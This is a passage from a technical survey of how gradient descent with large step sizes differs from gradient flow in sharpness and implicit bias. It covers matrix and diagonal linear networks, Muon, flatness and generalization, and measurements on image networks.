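When the starting weights were small, GD ended at a sharpness close to S_min regardless of step size, as long as training succeeded. The final sharpness rose with the starting scale until it reached 2/η, then stayed there. In two runs from a scale of 0.35, the sharpness never reached the threshold of 100 at η = 0.02, but at η = 0.1 it reached the threshold of 20 and training entered the edge of stability.

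The sharpness at initialization mattered much less. GD still reached a minimum from many large initializations with sharpness far above 2/η, though some runs diverged at the largest scales. Residual initializations gave similar plots.

As in the two-weight network, GD can reduce sharpness substantially only when GF would end with sharpness above 2/η or when the residual is large. Large starting weights can put the sharpness of the GF end point far above 2/η. Small starting weights usually keep it below 2/η, except on badly conditioned data, where even a balanced GF end point can be sharp.

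The same pattern appeared when Marion and Chizat replaced the linear layers with layers that use a smooth version of the rectifier and trained on noiseless data. With noise in the labels, the sharpness reached 2/η for every step size and starting scale they tried. They suspect that fitting the noise made the network sharp. They did not test this, but if they are right, small starting weights keep GF solutions flat only when the function to be fitted is simple.

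### Steps of up to four over the sharpness

Suppose that training starts beside a minimum that is too sharp for the step size. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved that GD can still converge when the weights are two vectors x and y whose inner product must equal a positive number Φ. For almost every start, it does so if

η ≤ min{ 4/(‖x‖² + ‖y‖² + 4Φ), 1/(3Φ) },

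with x and y taken at the start. Near an unbalanced minimum, the first limit is almost 4 divided by the sharpness.

The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² falls at every step or every second step as GD moves away from the sharp region. In the second, GD enters the neighborhood of a flatter minimum, and the proof partitions the weight space in detail to show that GD ends up in a region where it converges steadily. At the limit, ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² equals the sharpness, so it is at most 2/η, which gives ‖x − y‖² ≤ 2/η − 2Φ. With the largest permitted step, the final ‖x − y‖² is less than half its starting value plus 2Φ.

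This guarantee can be very pessimistic. In one of their simulations, Φ is 1, x starts with length 18 and y with length 0.09, and the step size is about 0.0122. GF would conserve the imbalance and end at a sharpness of about 324, above the threshold of 164. GD instead reduces the distance between x and y from 17.9986 to 0.0154, which corresponds to a sharpness of 2.0002, close to the minimum of 2. However, the step size is only about 1% below the exact limit that Liang and Montúfar later derived, and their theorem shows that behavior near this limit is irregular, so other starting points may not give such a good result.

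For full matrices X and Y, the results are weaker. Wang and colleagues prove convergence only when the target is a multiple of the identity matrix and each factor is a single column, x and y, which first become parallel and then converge. For a general target, they assume convergence and prove that the end point satisfies c(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖²) < 2/η, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and c > 0 depends on the matrices' dimensions. In their simulations, step sizes above 2/sharpness shrank the gap between the factors' norms, while smaller ones left the norms almost unchanged.

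In deeper factorizations, Kamber and Parhi started GD near a minimum that, by their exact formula, was too sharp for the step size, and GD left it.

### Steps too large for every minimum

When η exceeds 2/S_min, no minimum is stable under GD. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, by Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, studies deep matrix factorization at step sizes just above this threshold. They assume that the layers' singular vectors are already aligned with each other and with the target, which splits the problem into one scalar network for each singular value of the target.

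For a singular value σ, the flattest minimum of its scalar network has sharpness S = Lσ^(2−2/L). Ghosh and colleagues start the last layer at zero and the others at a small number α. For step sizes between 2/S and 2√2/S, they prove that the imbalance between the last layer and the others never grows, and that it strictly shrinks whenever the product of the weights is below its target. GD keeps crossing the target, so they conclude that the imbalance decays to zero. The proof adapts Kreisler and colleagues' argument for scalar networks, where φ has the same upper limit of 2√2.

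With three layers and a target of 5, the flattest minimum has all three weights equal to 5^(1/3) ≈ 1.71, and its sharpness is 3 · 5^(4/3) ≈ 25.65. No minimum is stable at step sizes above 2/25.65 ≈ 0.078, but the theorem's range extends to about 0.110. At η = 0.09, the theorem allows any α up to about 0.56, so this condition on the initialization is mild.

We can compare the procedures by starting both at (2, 2, 1.2), near an unbalanced minimum. At this starting point, the product is 4.8, the loss is 0.02 and the imbalance is C = 2² − 1.2² = 2.56. The updates give the following outcomes.

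| Procedure | Threshold 2/η | Imbalance C at the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF | none | 2.56 | converges, sharpness 28.85 |
| GD, η = 0.05 | 40 | 2.56 | converges, sharpness 28.84 |
| GD, η = 0.075 | 26.67 | at most 1.55 | converges, sharpness between 25.65 and 26.67 |
| GD, η = 0.09 | 22.2 | tends to 0 | never converges, loss alternates between 0.62 and 1.39 |

At η = 0.075, just below the limit, the final sharpness must lie in the narrow range between that of the flattest minimum and the threshold. The residual first grows with alternating sign, and the loss peaks at about 0.56 after sixteen steps. The oscillation then reduces the imbalance until a minimum becomes stable. There the oscillation dies out and the balancing stops, so some imbalance remains.

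At η = 0.09 the oscillation does not die out. The imbalance falls from 2.56 to 1.50 in ten steps, and once the weights are nearly equal, the imbalance shrinks by about 8% every two steps. All three weights end up alternating between about 1.49 and 1.83, on either side of 1.71. The sharpness is about 10 at the lower value, which is below the threshold, and about 38 at the higher value, which is above it.

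Tracking the GFS sharpness φ separates these effects. In the last run, φ falls from 28.85 to 25.65, the lowest sharpness of any minimum, although GD never reaches a minimum. If the step size then drops below 0.078, GD can settle at the flattest minimum. Ghosh and colleagues suggest training this way, with a large step size to balance the layers and then a smaller one to converge.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an orbit of two alternating points exists throughout their range of step sizes, which extends to 1.41 times the limiting step size. The orbit may not be stable over that whole range. In Hofmann's two-weight case, it becomes unstable at 1.24 times the limiting step size, so the alternating orbit best describes the lower part of the range.

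When the target has several singular values, the directions begin to oscillate one at a time as the step size increases. Ghosh and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 50 × 50 matrices on a target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9, for which their formula gives limiting step sizes of about 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. At step sizes between the first two limits, only the strongest direction kept oscillating. The network fitted the other two exactly, although the second oscillated at first.

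This theory's main gap is its assumption about alignment. Ghosh and colleagues prove that their two types of initialization satisfy it, but they leave open how singular vectors align during training with large steps. Their analysis of the oscillation also covers only the final state, after the layers have become balanced.

### Parallel pathways

In a model that sums the outputs of several parallel deep linear networks, a large step size can also affect how the signal is divided among these pathways. For a target of 5 and three layers, the solution has sharpness 25.65 if one pathway carries the whole signal and 6 · 2.5^(4/3) ≈ 20.36 if two pathways carry half each. For step sizes between about 0.078 and 0.098, only the second solution is stable.

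GF tends to produce the unshared solution. When each pathway starts balanced, its strength s grows at a rate proportional to s^(4/3) in this example, so the pathway that starts stronger increases its lead. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) argues that GD with a large step drifts back towards an equal division. The argument relies on the constrained path of Damian and colleagues and assumes aligned singular vectors and balanced layers.

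### Muon

The threshold 2/η applies to plain GD, and other optimizers can reach balanced solutions without it. Muon, which developers of large language models have recently adopted, sets all singular values of each gradient matrix to 1 and keeps the singular vectors. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) compares it with GD on a product of two matrices. The comparison uses Muon without momentum, the running average of past gradients that practical versions include.

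Once the singular vectors have aligned, each Muon step changes every singular value by exactly η, whatever the size of the gradient. In the flow limit, Muon therefore conserves the difference p − q between corresponding singular values of the two factors, whereas GF conserves p² − q². For a target singular value m, Muon flow ends at sharpness 2m + (p − q)², and GF ends at √((p² − q²)² + 4m²). Starting from p = 2 and q = 1 with m = 5, Muon flow ends at 11 and GF at 10.44. Starting from p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, both end within about 0.1% of the minimum, 10. Consistent with this, Rhee and colleagues find that both optimizers reach balanced solutions as the starting weights shrink towards zero.

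GD diverges if the step size is too large. Muon's steps have a fixed length, so with a large step size it moves quickly to the neighborhood of the minima and then oscillates there until the step size shrinks. Halving the step size at every step is enough to make it converge. Muon can therefore settle at sharp minima that GD would be forced away from.

Rhee and colleagues support these claims with calculations and experiments, not rigorous proofs. A balanced solution is also not evidence that Muon trains better. Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) tuned Muon and AdamW, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, on low-rank matrix factorization in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*. Muon did not consistently outperform AdamW, and several of its previously reported advantages depended on the choice of settings.

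## Diagonal linear networks, where the two solutions predict differently

In a scalar network or a matrix factorization, every minimum computes the same function, so GF and GD can end at different weights that make identical predictions. Sharpness can affect predictions only if more than one function fits the training data. In regression, this happens when there are fewer training examples than input features, since many coefficient vectors then fit the data perfectly.

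In plain linear regression, the step size doesn't influence which of these vectors GD finds, as Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) note in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*. It does have an influence in a diagonal linear network, which computes the same kind of function from different weights:

f(x) = ⟨u₊² − u₋², x⟩.

The model is a linear regression with coefficients β = u₊² − u₋², where the vectors u₊ and u₋ have one entry per feature and the squares apply entry by entry. GD updates u₊ and u₋ instead of β. Having two vectors allows coefficients of either sign.

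### One example and two features

Suppose the true relation is y = x₁ + x₂, so the correct coefficients are (1, 1). The only training example has features (2, 1) and label 3, so any β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 3 fits it. At a minimum of the loss, the sharpness is the squared length of the output's gradient, which is 4Σ(u₊² + u₋²)x². If one of the two weights for each feature is close to zero, the sharpness is about 4(4|β₁| + |β₂|), which equals 12 + 8β₁ for β₁ between 0 and 1.5.

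GF from very small weights ends near (1.5, 0), which relies only on the larger feature. GD with η above 2/24 ≈ 0.083 cannot settle there, so if it converges, it must put some weight on the smaller feature. The table lists the coefficients at which the sharpness equals 2/η. The error is the expected squared error on new inputs with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1.

| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Coefficients at the threshold | Error |
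|---|---|---|---|
| GF end point | none | (1.5, 0), sharpness 24 | 1.25 |
| 0.09 | 22.2 | (1.28, 0.44) | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 20 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0.12 | 16.7 | (0.58, 1.83) | 0.87 |
| 0.15 | 13.3 | (0.17, 2.67) | 3.47 |
| flattest minimum | 12 | (0, 3) | 5 |

Some flattening improves predictions, but too much makes them worse. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a network with a single weight vector, one training example and positive features, the solution with the smallest weights uses only the largest feature, while the flattest solution uses only the smallest. In their simulations, the error first fell and then rose as the step size grew. GD diverged at many step sizes for which stable minima still existed, so it never came close to the flattest minimum. As a result, every large-step run that converged predicted better than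 GF, even though the flattest minimum predicts worse than GF.

### The optimization problem behind the gradient flow solution

For this model, a short calculation gives the end point of GF. Let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to β_i. GF changes u₊,i at the rate −2g_i u₊,i and u₋,i at the rate 2g_i u₋,i, so their product c_i = u₊,i u₋,i stays constant. If a = u₊,i + u₋,i and b = u₊,i − u₋,i, then β_i = ab and a² − b² = 4c_i. Each feature therefore has its own two-weight network, and c_i is the familiar imbalance in other coordinates.

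If every weight starts at α, then β_i = 2α² sinh θ_i, where θ_i is −4 times the integral of g_i over time. The vector g is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, and therefore so is θ. At the end of GF, the numbers arcsinh(β_i/2α²) thus form a weighted sum of the training inputs. This is exactly the optimality condition for minimizing

Q(β) = Σ_i [β_i arcsinh(β_i/2α²) − √(β_i² + 4α⁴) + 2α²]

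over all β that fit the data. Q is strictly convex, so there is only one solution, and GF must end there if it reaches zero loss. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* for a more general network whose layers have separate weights. Woodworth and colleagues had found the version with shared weights.

For small α, called the "rich" regime, Q is roughly ln(1/α²) times the ℓ1 norm Σ|β_i|. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm favors sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero. For large α, called the "kernel" regime, Q is roughly proportional to Σβ_i², and minimizing it spreads the coefficients over many features. In the example above, GF converges to (1.49, 0.01) with sharpness 23.9 when α = 0.01, and to (1.21, 0.58) with sharpness 45.7 when α = 1.

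The same formula lets Kreisler and colleagues compute the GFS sharpness φ without simulating gradient flow. At any point in a GD run, they compute the products c_i and solve the convex problem, with an extra linear term because u₊ and u₋ are no longer equal. The solution β and the products determine the weights at the GF end point, since u₊² + u₋² = √(β² + 4c²) for each feature. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at those weights is φ.

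### A hundred simulated runs

Kreisler and colleagues used this method to test whether φ keeps falling outside the scalar networks covered by their proof. They drew 50 random datasets with 50 examples and 100 features each, where every feature had mean 5 and variance 5. For each dataset, they computed the sharpness of the flattest solution and the largest step size at which that solution is stable. They ran GD at 0.85 and 0.99 times this step size until the loss fell below 0.01. At these step sizes, GD can converge only to minima whose sharpness is at most about 18% and 1%, respectively, above the lowest possible.

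In the run shown in detail, φ stayed constant until the sharpness λ crossed 2/η, then fell to about 2/η. Eight other curves have the same shape.

Over all 100 runs, Kreisler and colleagues recorded 70,539 changes in φ. Roughly 78% were negative, and no increase exceeded 0.00104 times the threshold. They describe the increases as few, small and early, but don't say how many of the other 15,500 or so steps were increases and how many left φ unchanged. Although each increase was small, their sum may not be. The evidence is therefore strong that φ falls over a run, but weaker that it falls at every step, and it comes from one kind of random data.

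### How the step size changes the predictor

Write z_i = 2ηg_i. A GD step multiplies u₊,i by 1 − z_i and u₋,i by 1 + z_i, so

c_i ← c_i(1 − z_i²).

This is the same rule as for two weights, but each feature now has its own gradient, and features with large gradients lose their imbalance faster. Repeating the GF calculation with these factors shows that, if GD converges with every |z_i| below 1, its end point minimizes a version of Q in which the final c_i replaces α² and the term ΣD_iβ_i is added. Here D_i is the sum of ln((1 + z_i)/(1 − z_i)) − 2z_i over all steps.

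Even and colleagues proved this form of the result for GD and SGD, with any sequence of step sizes for which the run converges. They define the gain of a feature as the logarithm of the factor by which its c_i has shrunk. For small α, the penalty on |β_i| is proportional to ln(1/α²) plus the gain. At α = 0.1 the first part is 4.6, so a gain of 2.3 raises a feature's penalty by 50%. If all features have the same gain, GD acts like GF started from smaller weights, which favors sparse solutions. If the gain is concentrated on a few features, GD avoids them.

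Even and colleagues also show that the total gain equals, up to constant factors, η² times the sum of the losses over the run. Slower training therefore produces more gain, as in the two-weight network. Just below the step size at which GD stops converging, the loss decays so slowly that the gain can become arbitrarily large.

### When large steps lead to sparser solutions

*Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (Nacson et al., 2022) shows that, when the features do not have mean zero, a large step size can move GD from the kernel regime to the rich one, even from a start where GF would stay in the kernel regime. The paper proves that a minimum can be stable for GD only if a weighted ℓ1 norm of β is below a certain bound, and that this constraint leads to good predictions when the true coefficients are sparse.

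We can see where such a bound comes from by nudging the weights so that the outputs for all examples move together. The curvature in the best such direction shows that the sharpness at a minimum is at least

4 Σ_i (u₊,i² + u₋,i²) m_i²,

where m_i is the average of feature i over the training examples. Since u₊² + u₋² is at least |β_i|, a minimum can be stable only if Σ|β_i|m_i² ≤ 1/(2η). The sum u₊² + u₋² also grows with c_i, so a kernel-regime solution with large c_i is sharp. To settle, GD has to shrink the c_i, and this moves it towards the rich regime.

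In the simulations of Kreisler and colleagues, the feature means are all near 5, so this lower bound is about 100 times the ℓ1 norm of β. Flat solutions on their data therefore have a small ℓ1 norm.

### When large steps lead to denser solutions

If the features have mean zero, the bound above gives no information. For independent Gaussian features, Matveev and colleagues show that sharpness is instead roughly proportional to the largest weight. A flat solution then has small coefficients spread over many features, so it is dense rather than sparse.

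Even and colleagues ran experiments on such data. One used 20 examples with 30 features, labels that depended on only three features, and small starting weights. At small step sizes, GD and SGD both performed like GF. As the step size grew, the test loss of SGD fell while that of GD rose.

The difference comes from the gains. At β = 0 on these data, the full-batch gradient is close to −β*, where β* is the true coefficient vector. It is large for the relevant features and almost zero for the others, so GD builds up gain almost only on the relevant features. SGD with one example per step has noisy gradients whose average square is about the same for every feature, so its gain is spread evenly, which favors sparse solutions. SGD's gain is also larger than GD's by a factor of about the number of examples.

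Even and colleagues prove convergence only for moderately large steps. They observed in simulations that the first few steps largely determine how the gain is distributed. Their account of the edge of stability is also informal. GD first follows GF towards the sparse solution, which is too sharp for the step size. Near that solution, the weights of the irrelevant features are almost zero and barely move, so only the relevant coefficients oscillate. These coefficients then drift towards zero until GD reaches a solution with sharpness just below 2/η.

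*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) supports the favorable view of SGD. It describes a phase in which the loss levels off above zero while the noise drives the irrelevant coefficients to zero exponentially fast. Lowering the step size afterwards recovers the sparsest predictor.

### The neglected term

Even and colleagues treated the extra term with D_i as negligible. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue in *Mind the Drift* that D_i, which they call the drift, matters when steps are large. For small z, a step adds about z² to the gain and about ⅔z³ to the drift. Both accumulate while the gradient keeps its sign. When GD oscillates and the gradient changes sign at every step, the contributions to the drift almost cancel, but the gain keeps growing. The drift can offset the penalty on the relevant features or add to it, depending on its direction.

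Their worked example has three features and two training examples, (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), both with label 3.1. With β written as the product of two weight vectors, the sparse solution (0, 0, 3.1) has a sharpness of at least 6.2, while the dense solution (2.19, 2.19, 0) can have a sharpness as low as 4.4. At a step size of 0.3, the threshold is 6.7, and GD ended close to the sparse solution without reaching the edge of stability. At 0.4, the threshold is 5, and GD oscillated and ended at a denser solution.

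Sanyal and colleagues attribute the first result to drift that offsets most of the gain. The stability threshold explains much of the contrast without drift, because GD can settle at the sparse solution only with the smaller step size. At a step size of 0.4, the third coefficient of a stable solution can be at most about 1.05. Drift is needed to explain which stable solution GD reaches.

They also modified GD so that features with small gradients receive more gain. With 48 examples and 768 features, four of them relevant, the modified method came much closer to the true coefficients than GD or SGD with batches of 12. Using large steps with SGD therefore does not guarantee accurate sparse recovery. The experiment did not include GF, so we cannot tell whether SGD improved on GF.

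### Do flatter minima generalize better?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether flatness causes generalization, meaning good performance on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the usual explanation into the hypotheses that flat minima generalize better and that GD favors minima with a large volume around them, which are flat. Two arguments support the first hypothesis. A flat minimum tolerates rounding, so its weights take less information to store, which makes the model simpler in one sense. In classification, small changes to the weights of a flat model don't change the predicted classes of nearby points, which suggests a wide margin between classes.

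*Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments that also support this. In 2017 Keskar and colleagues observed that larger batches tended to increase both sharpness and error on new data. In 2020 Jiang and colleagues compared many proposed predictors of generalization on a large scale and found that those based on sharpness correlated most strongly with generalization.

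The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues also applies to the diagonal network, since increasing u₊ and u₋ together can keep β fixed while the sharpness grows without limit. But each β has a lowest possible sharpness, which depends on the predictor, not the particular weights. One could therefore answer the objection by using this minimum as the measure, since rescaling does not affect it.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested such measures in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* and found that they do not predict generalization well either. The correlation was clearly positive in some restricted settings, such as one type of image network trained on CIFAR-10 with a particular combination of data augmentations. It disappeared when they compared all the models together, and it was much weaker for vision transformers. They advise against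 general statements that flatter minima generalize better, because whether they do depends on the data, the type of model and how training starts.

Later work has strengthened the case against a general rule linking flatness to better generalization. In the large-scale experiments of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to find flat minima, often led to sharper minima. These sharper minima could coincide with better generalization, calibration and robustness. The paper also found that a tighter decision boundary can increase sharpness in models that generalize perfectly.

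Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) prove in *Flat Minima and Generalization* that the link between flatness and generalization can fail even for smooth convex losses. A flat minimum of the training loss can have an expected loss on new data that stays above a fixed constant, while a sharp minimum generalizes as well as possible. A sharpness-aware form of GD can also find a flat minimum that generalizes this poorly.

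These findings are compatible with the earlier positive ones if flatness helps only when the flat solutions resemble the true function. Matveev and colleagues suggest this explanation, citing a result by Ding and colleagues that, in a matrix regression problem, the flattest solutions lie close to those with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which are known to generalize well there. The diagonal network also fits this explanation. When the true coefficients are sparse, flatness tends to help if the features have large means and to hurt if they have mean zero.

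Matveev and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on image data with a range of step sizes. On 5,000 MNIST digits with squared loss, the test loss was lowest at an intermediate step size, but there was no such pattern on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same loss. The small step sizes that reproduce GF did not generalize best in any of their settings.

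## Measurements on nonlinear networks

No known formula gives the end point of gradient flow in a nonlinear network, so researchers have to simulate the flow. Cohen and colleagues did this for more than a dozen networks and compared the path of GF with that of GD. In most of these networks, GF reached regions far too sharp for GD to remain stable at a practical step size. Kreisler and colleagues also measured the GFS sharpness φ repeatedly during training, but only in a few small runs. In all of those runs, φ fell to about 2/η.

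### Simulating the flow

Both groups followed GF with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) instead of the simplest approach, GD with a tiny step size. For each step, RK4 computes the gradient at four nearby points and moves along a weighted average of these gradients. This follows a curved path much more closely than a GD step of the same size does.

On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, an RK4 step of size h multiplies the error by

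1 − z + z²/2 − z³/6 + z⁴/24, with z = hλ,

while exact GF multiplies it by e^(−z). At z = 1 the two factors are 0.375 and 0.368, and at z = 0.5 they differ by only 0.0002. RK4 has a stability threshold of its own, though, at z ≈ 2.79, so its steps have to shrink as the sharpness grows. Cohen and colleagues set h = α/λ, where λ is the most recent measurement of the sharpness and α is 1 or 0.5. With α = 1, the simulation stays stable unless the sharpness nearly triples between two measurements.

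The method takes a lot of computation because the steepest direction limits the size of each step, while the shallow directions determine how long the flow needs to fit the data. On the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, GF took about 15 units of time to train a VGG (a standard convolutional network), and the sharpness peaked at 2,228. With α = 1, this takes up to 33,000 RK4 steps, or about 130,000 gradients over the whole training set. GD with η = 0.16 trained the same network in 329 steps, with one gradient each.

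Cohen and colleagues stopped their simulations at 99% training accuracy, or earlier if the run became too slow, so they report the sharpness along the GF path and not at its end. Kreisler and colleagues continued until the training loss was below 10⁻⁵, which is much closer to the definition of φ.

### How long gradient descent follows the flow

Cohen and colleagues measured the distance between the weights that GF reaches at time t and the weights that GD reaches after t/η steps. Storing every set of weights would have taken too much disk space, so they multiplied each set by a fixed random matrix and compared the much shorter resulting vectors.

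Their main experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and eleven networks. Five were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 200 units and a different activation function in each network. The other six were convolutional, with two layers of 32 channels, and covered every combination of three activation functions and two types of pooling (the operation that shrinks the image between layers). For each network, they chose step sizes whose thresholds were spread between the initial sharpness and the highest sharpness on the GF path.

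| Networks | Does GD stay close to GF until the sharpness reaches 2/η? |
|---|---|
| The 5 of the 11 with smooth components only | yes |
| The 6 of the 11 with ReLU, hardtanh or max-pooling | some do, some do not |
| One-hidden-layer tanh network fitted to a polynomial | yes |
| Two VGGs and a ResNet on all of CIFAR-10 | yes |
| Linear network with 20 layers | no |
| Small Transformer trained on Wikipedia text | no |

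Theory guarantees the close agreement in the smooth networks only as η goes to zero. The quadratic model suggests why it also occurs at finite step sizes. In a shallow direction with ηλ = 0.01, one GD step multiplies the error by 0.99, and GF multiplies it by 0.99005 over the same time. In a steep direction with ηλ = 1.9, the factors are −0.9 and 0.15. They differ greatly, but both shrink the error, so little of it remains in that direction to separate the paths.

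ReLU, hardtanh and max-pooling make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and there the gradient flow equation may have no solution or more than one. When Cohen and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network, GD moved away from the gradient flow path computed with the Runge-Kutta method (RK4) from the beginning of training, and the GD loss began to oscillate slightly before the sharpness reached 2/η. They could not tell whether the gradient flow solution did not exist there or their Runge-Kutta step sizes were too large to follow it. In such a network, the sharpness φ of the gradient flow solution may start to change before GD reaches the edge of stability.

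### How the paths part

The oscillation of GD grows slowly when the sharpness is just above 2/η. At 1% above, each step multiplies the displacement along the steepest direction by −1.02, which enlarges it about seventyfold in 215 steps. In a tanh network trained with η = 0.01, Cohen and colleagues saw the loss spike about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed 2/η = 200. Until then the oscillation was too small to affect the loss much. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes the same delay, in which GD stays close to GF just after the crossing because the oscillation has not yet begun to push it towards flatter regions.

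After the spike, the GD run settled at the edge of stability. It did not diverge or move permanently to a much flatter region. With squared loss, the next five eigenvalues of the Hessian also rose and levelled off just above 2/η, so GD was limiting the curvature in several directions at once.

This explains why Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E found in 2018 that the sharpness at the solutions of full-batch GD was close to 2/η, although stability only requires it to be at most 2/η. If the sharpness tends to rise whenever it is below 2/η, GD will usually end near that threshold.

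### How sharp gradient flow becomes

The largest differences between GF and GD appear in the three standard networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. Two of them use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics of a group of images.

| | VGG with batch normalization | VGG without | ResNet with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness at the start | 6.4 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
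| Highest sharpness GF reached | 2,228 | 2,462 | 761 |
| Training accuracy when GF stopped | 99% | 37.1% | 43.2% |
| Step size of a fast GD run | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| Threshold 2/η for that run | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| GD steps to the same accuracy, fast run | 329 | 355 | 99 |
| GD steps needed to stay below the threshold | at least 16,622 | at least 9,876 | at least 26,923 |

GF reached 180 to 760 times the sharpness at which the fast GD runs become unstable. Two of the three GF runs stopped long before finishing because the steps had become too small to continue, so their final peaks could be higher. Cohen and colleagues estimated these sharpness values from about 5,000 images, which adds some error, but not enough to explain the gap.

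In the last row, GD reproduces the GF path because its step size is small enough to remain stable throughout, but it takes 28 to 270 times as many steps. Such a small step size is impractical for these networks, so GD with a practical step size never gets close to the GF solution.

Small problems can behave differently. Cohen and colleagues fitted a one-hidden-layer tanh network to 20 points on a polynomial curve. Along the GF path, the sharpness rose by a factor of 1.2 for a polynomial of degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. At degree 3, almost any step size stable at the start remains stable, so GD and GF should end in nearly the same place.

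They also varied one property of a fully connected tanh network at a time and followed GF on CIFAR-10 images:

- Width: in networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer, the sharpness rose less as the width increased. They used two ways of scaling the weights. In one of them, known as the NTK parameterization, theory predicts no rise at all at infinite width, and the results are consistent with that. With ordinary scaling, it is unclear whether the trend continues from 512 to 1,024 units.
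- Depth: the sharpness rose more as they went from one to four hidden layers, with squared loss and with cross-entropy.
- Data: the sharpness rose more when they trained on more images.

The depth and width experiments used five random starts per network, and the width and data experiments used only cross-entropy. The effect of data agrees with the dataset difficulty of Yoo and colleagues, which grows with the number of examples. The effect of depth is less general, since the deeper SiLU networks of Yoo and colleagues ended flatter. The VGGs and the ResNet sharpened greatly at their usual widths, so the effect of width does not mean that wide modern networks avoid sharpening.

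In one case, GF flattened a convolutional ReLU network with batch normalization and squared loss. The sharpness started high, dropped steeply as soon as GF began, and never returned to its initial value. If GF ends with a sharpness below 2/η in such a network, the stability threshold gives no reason to expect GD to end any flatter.

In networks with batch normalization trained at very small step sizes, Cohen and colleagues sometimes found that the sharpness at the weights GD visited levelled off below 2/η. However, the highest sharpness among eight points on the line between successive weights did reach 2/η. Measuring only at the visited weights can therefore understate the sharpness along GD's path.

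### Measuring GFS sharpness during training

Cohen and colleagues ran GF from the start of training, which gives at most an estimate of the first value of φ. To see how φ changes, Kreisler and colleagues paused GD every 100 steps and ran RK4 from the current weights until the loss was below 10⁻⁵. They computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the endpoint, then resumed GD from where it had paused.

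They did this with squared loss for three networks:

| Network | Training images |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers, hardtanh activation | 1,000 from CIFAR-10 |
| VGG11 with batch normalization | 1,000 from CIFAR-10 |
| ResNet20 with batch normalization | 100 from CIFAR-10 |

In all three main runs, the ordinary sharpness λ rose unevenly to 2/η, φ fell to the same value from above, and the loss oscillated as it decreased. The same pattern appeared in fully connected networks with tanh and ReLU activations, and in training on 1,000 images of house numbers from the SVHN data set. In one of the three main runs and one of the two runs with other activations, φ rose slightly early in training.

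The threshold alone forces φ down to 2/η or below in any run that converges. The measurements also show that φ fell steadily and stopped near 2/η instead of dropping far below it, as it does in the two-weight network.

The smooth curves are weaker evidence of a steady fall than they appear, because Kreisler and colleagues measured only once every 100 steps and would have missed a rise followed by a larger fall within that interval. In the diagonal linear network and the two-feature model of Liu and colleagues, φ rises slightly at some steps, but their curves could look as smooth as those of the image networks if φ were measured every 100 steps.

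A second problem is that only one of the five architectures, the fully connected tanh network, is smooth everywhere. The others contain hardtanh or ReLU units, and because these have kinks, the flow may not be unique. For those networks, φ is strictly the sharpness of the point that RK4 reached with the chosen step sizes. φ also fell in the tanh run, so the fall is unlikely to be an artefact of the kinks.

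The effect would probably be larger in ordinary training than on these small data sets. GF reaches sharper solutions when there are more images to fit, so φ would start much higher on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images than on 1,000 or 100. On larger data sets, φ should therefore also fall, at least with squared loss and full batches, but whether it would fall as smoothly is unknown. Each plot follows a single run, so the experiments don't measure how much the result varies between random starts or step sizes.

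Nobody has established why φ rose early in some runs. One possible cause is that the step size and the residual were both large, which happens mostly at the start of training and is required for φ to rise in scalar networks. The other is that GD with kinked activations can leave the GF path before reaching the edge of stability. Measuring φ at every step in a smooth network and a kinked one, starting from the same weights, would help distinguish these causes.

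### Later measurements

In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) used squared loss on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to train a fully connected network, a convolutional network, and a small vision transformer with about 153,000 weights. They started GF from the GD weights 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached 2/η (500 for the transformer) and continued until 3,000 steps after that point (1,500 for the transformer).

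GF did not settle at the threshold in any of the three networks, and it drifted away from GD. Several other continuous-time models, which add a term for the oscillation, did settle there and stayed more than ten times closer to GD. The experiment extends the comparison to a transformer trained on images, but it doesn't measure φ because the runs end long before GF would converge.

Regis and Chewi integrated their flows with four plain gradient steps of size η/4 for each GD step. For GF this is the same as GD with a quarter of the step size, which becomes unstable at a sharpness of 8/η. The simulation for the fully connected network, with η = 0.05, is therefore reliable only up to a sharpness of 160, four times the threshold.

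Cutting the step size during training gives indirect evidence about φ without simulating GF. In one run, Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 when λ was about 200. The sharpness later rose to 300, so φ was probably at least 300 at the time of the cut. The sharpness of a convolutional ReLU network also rose after each cut, until it reached the new threshold or training finished.

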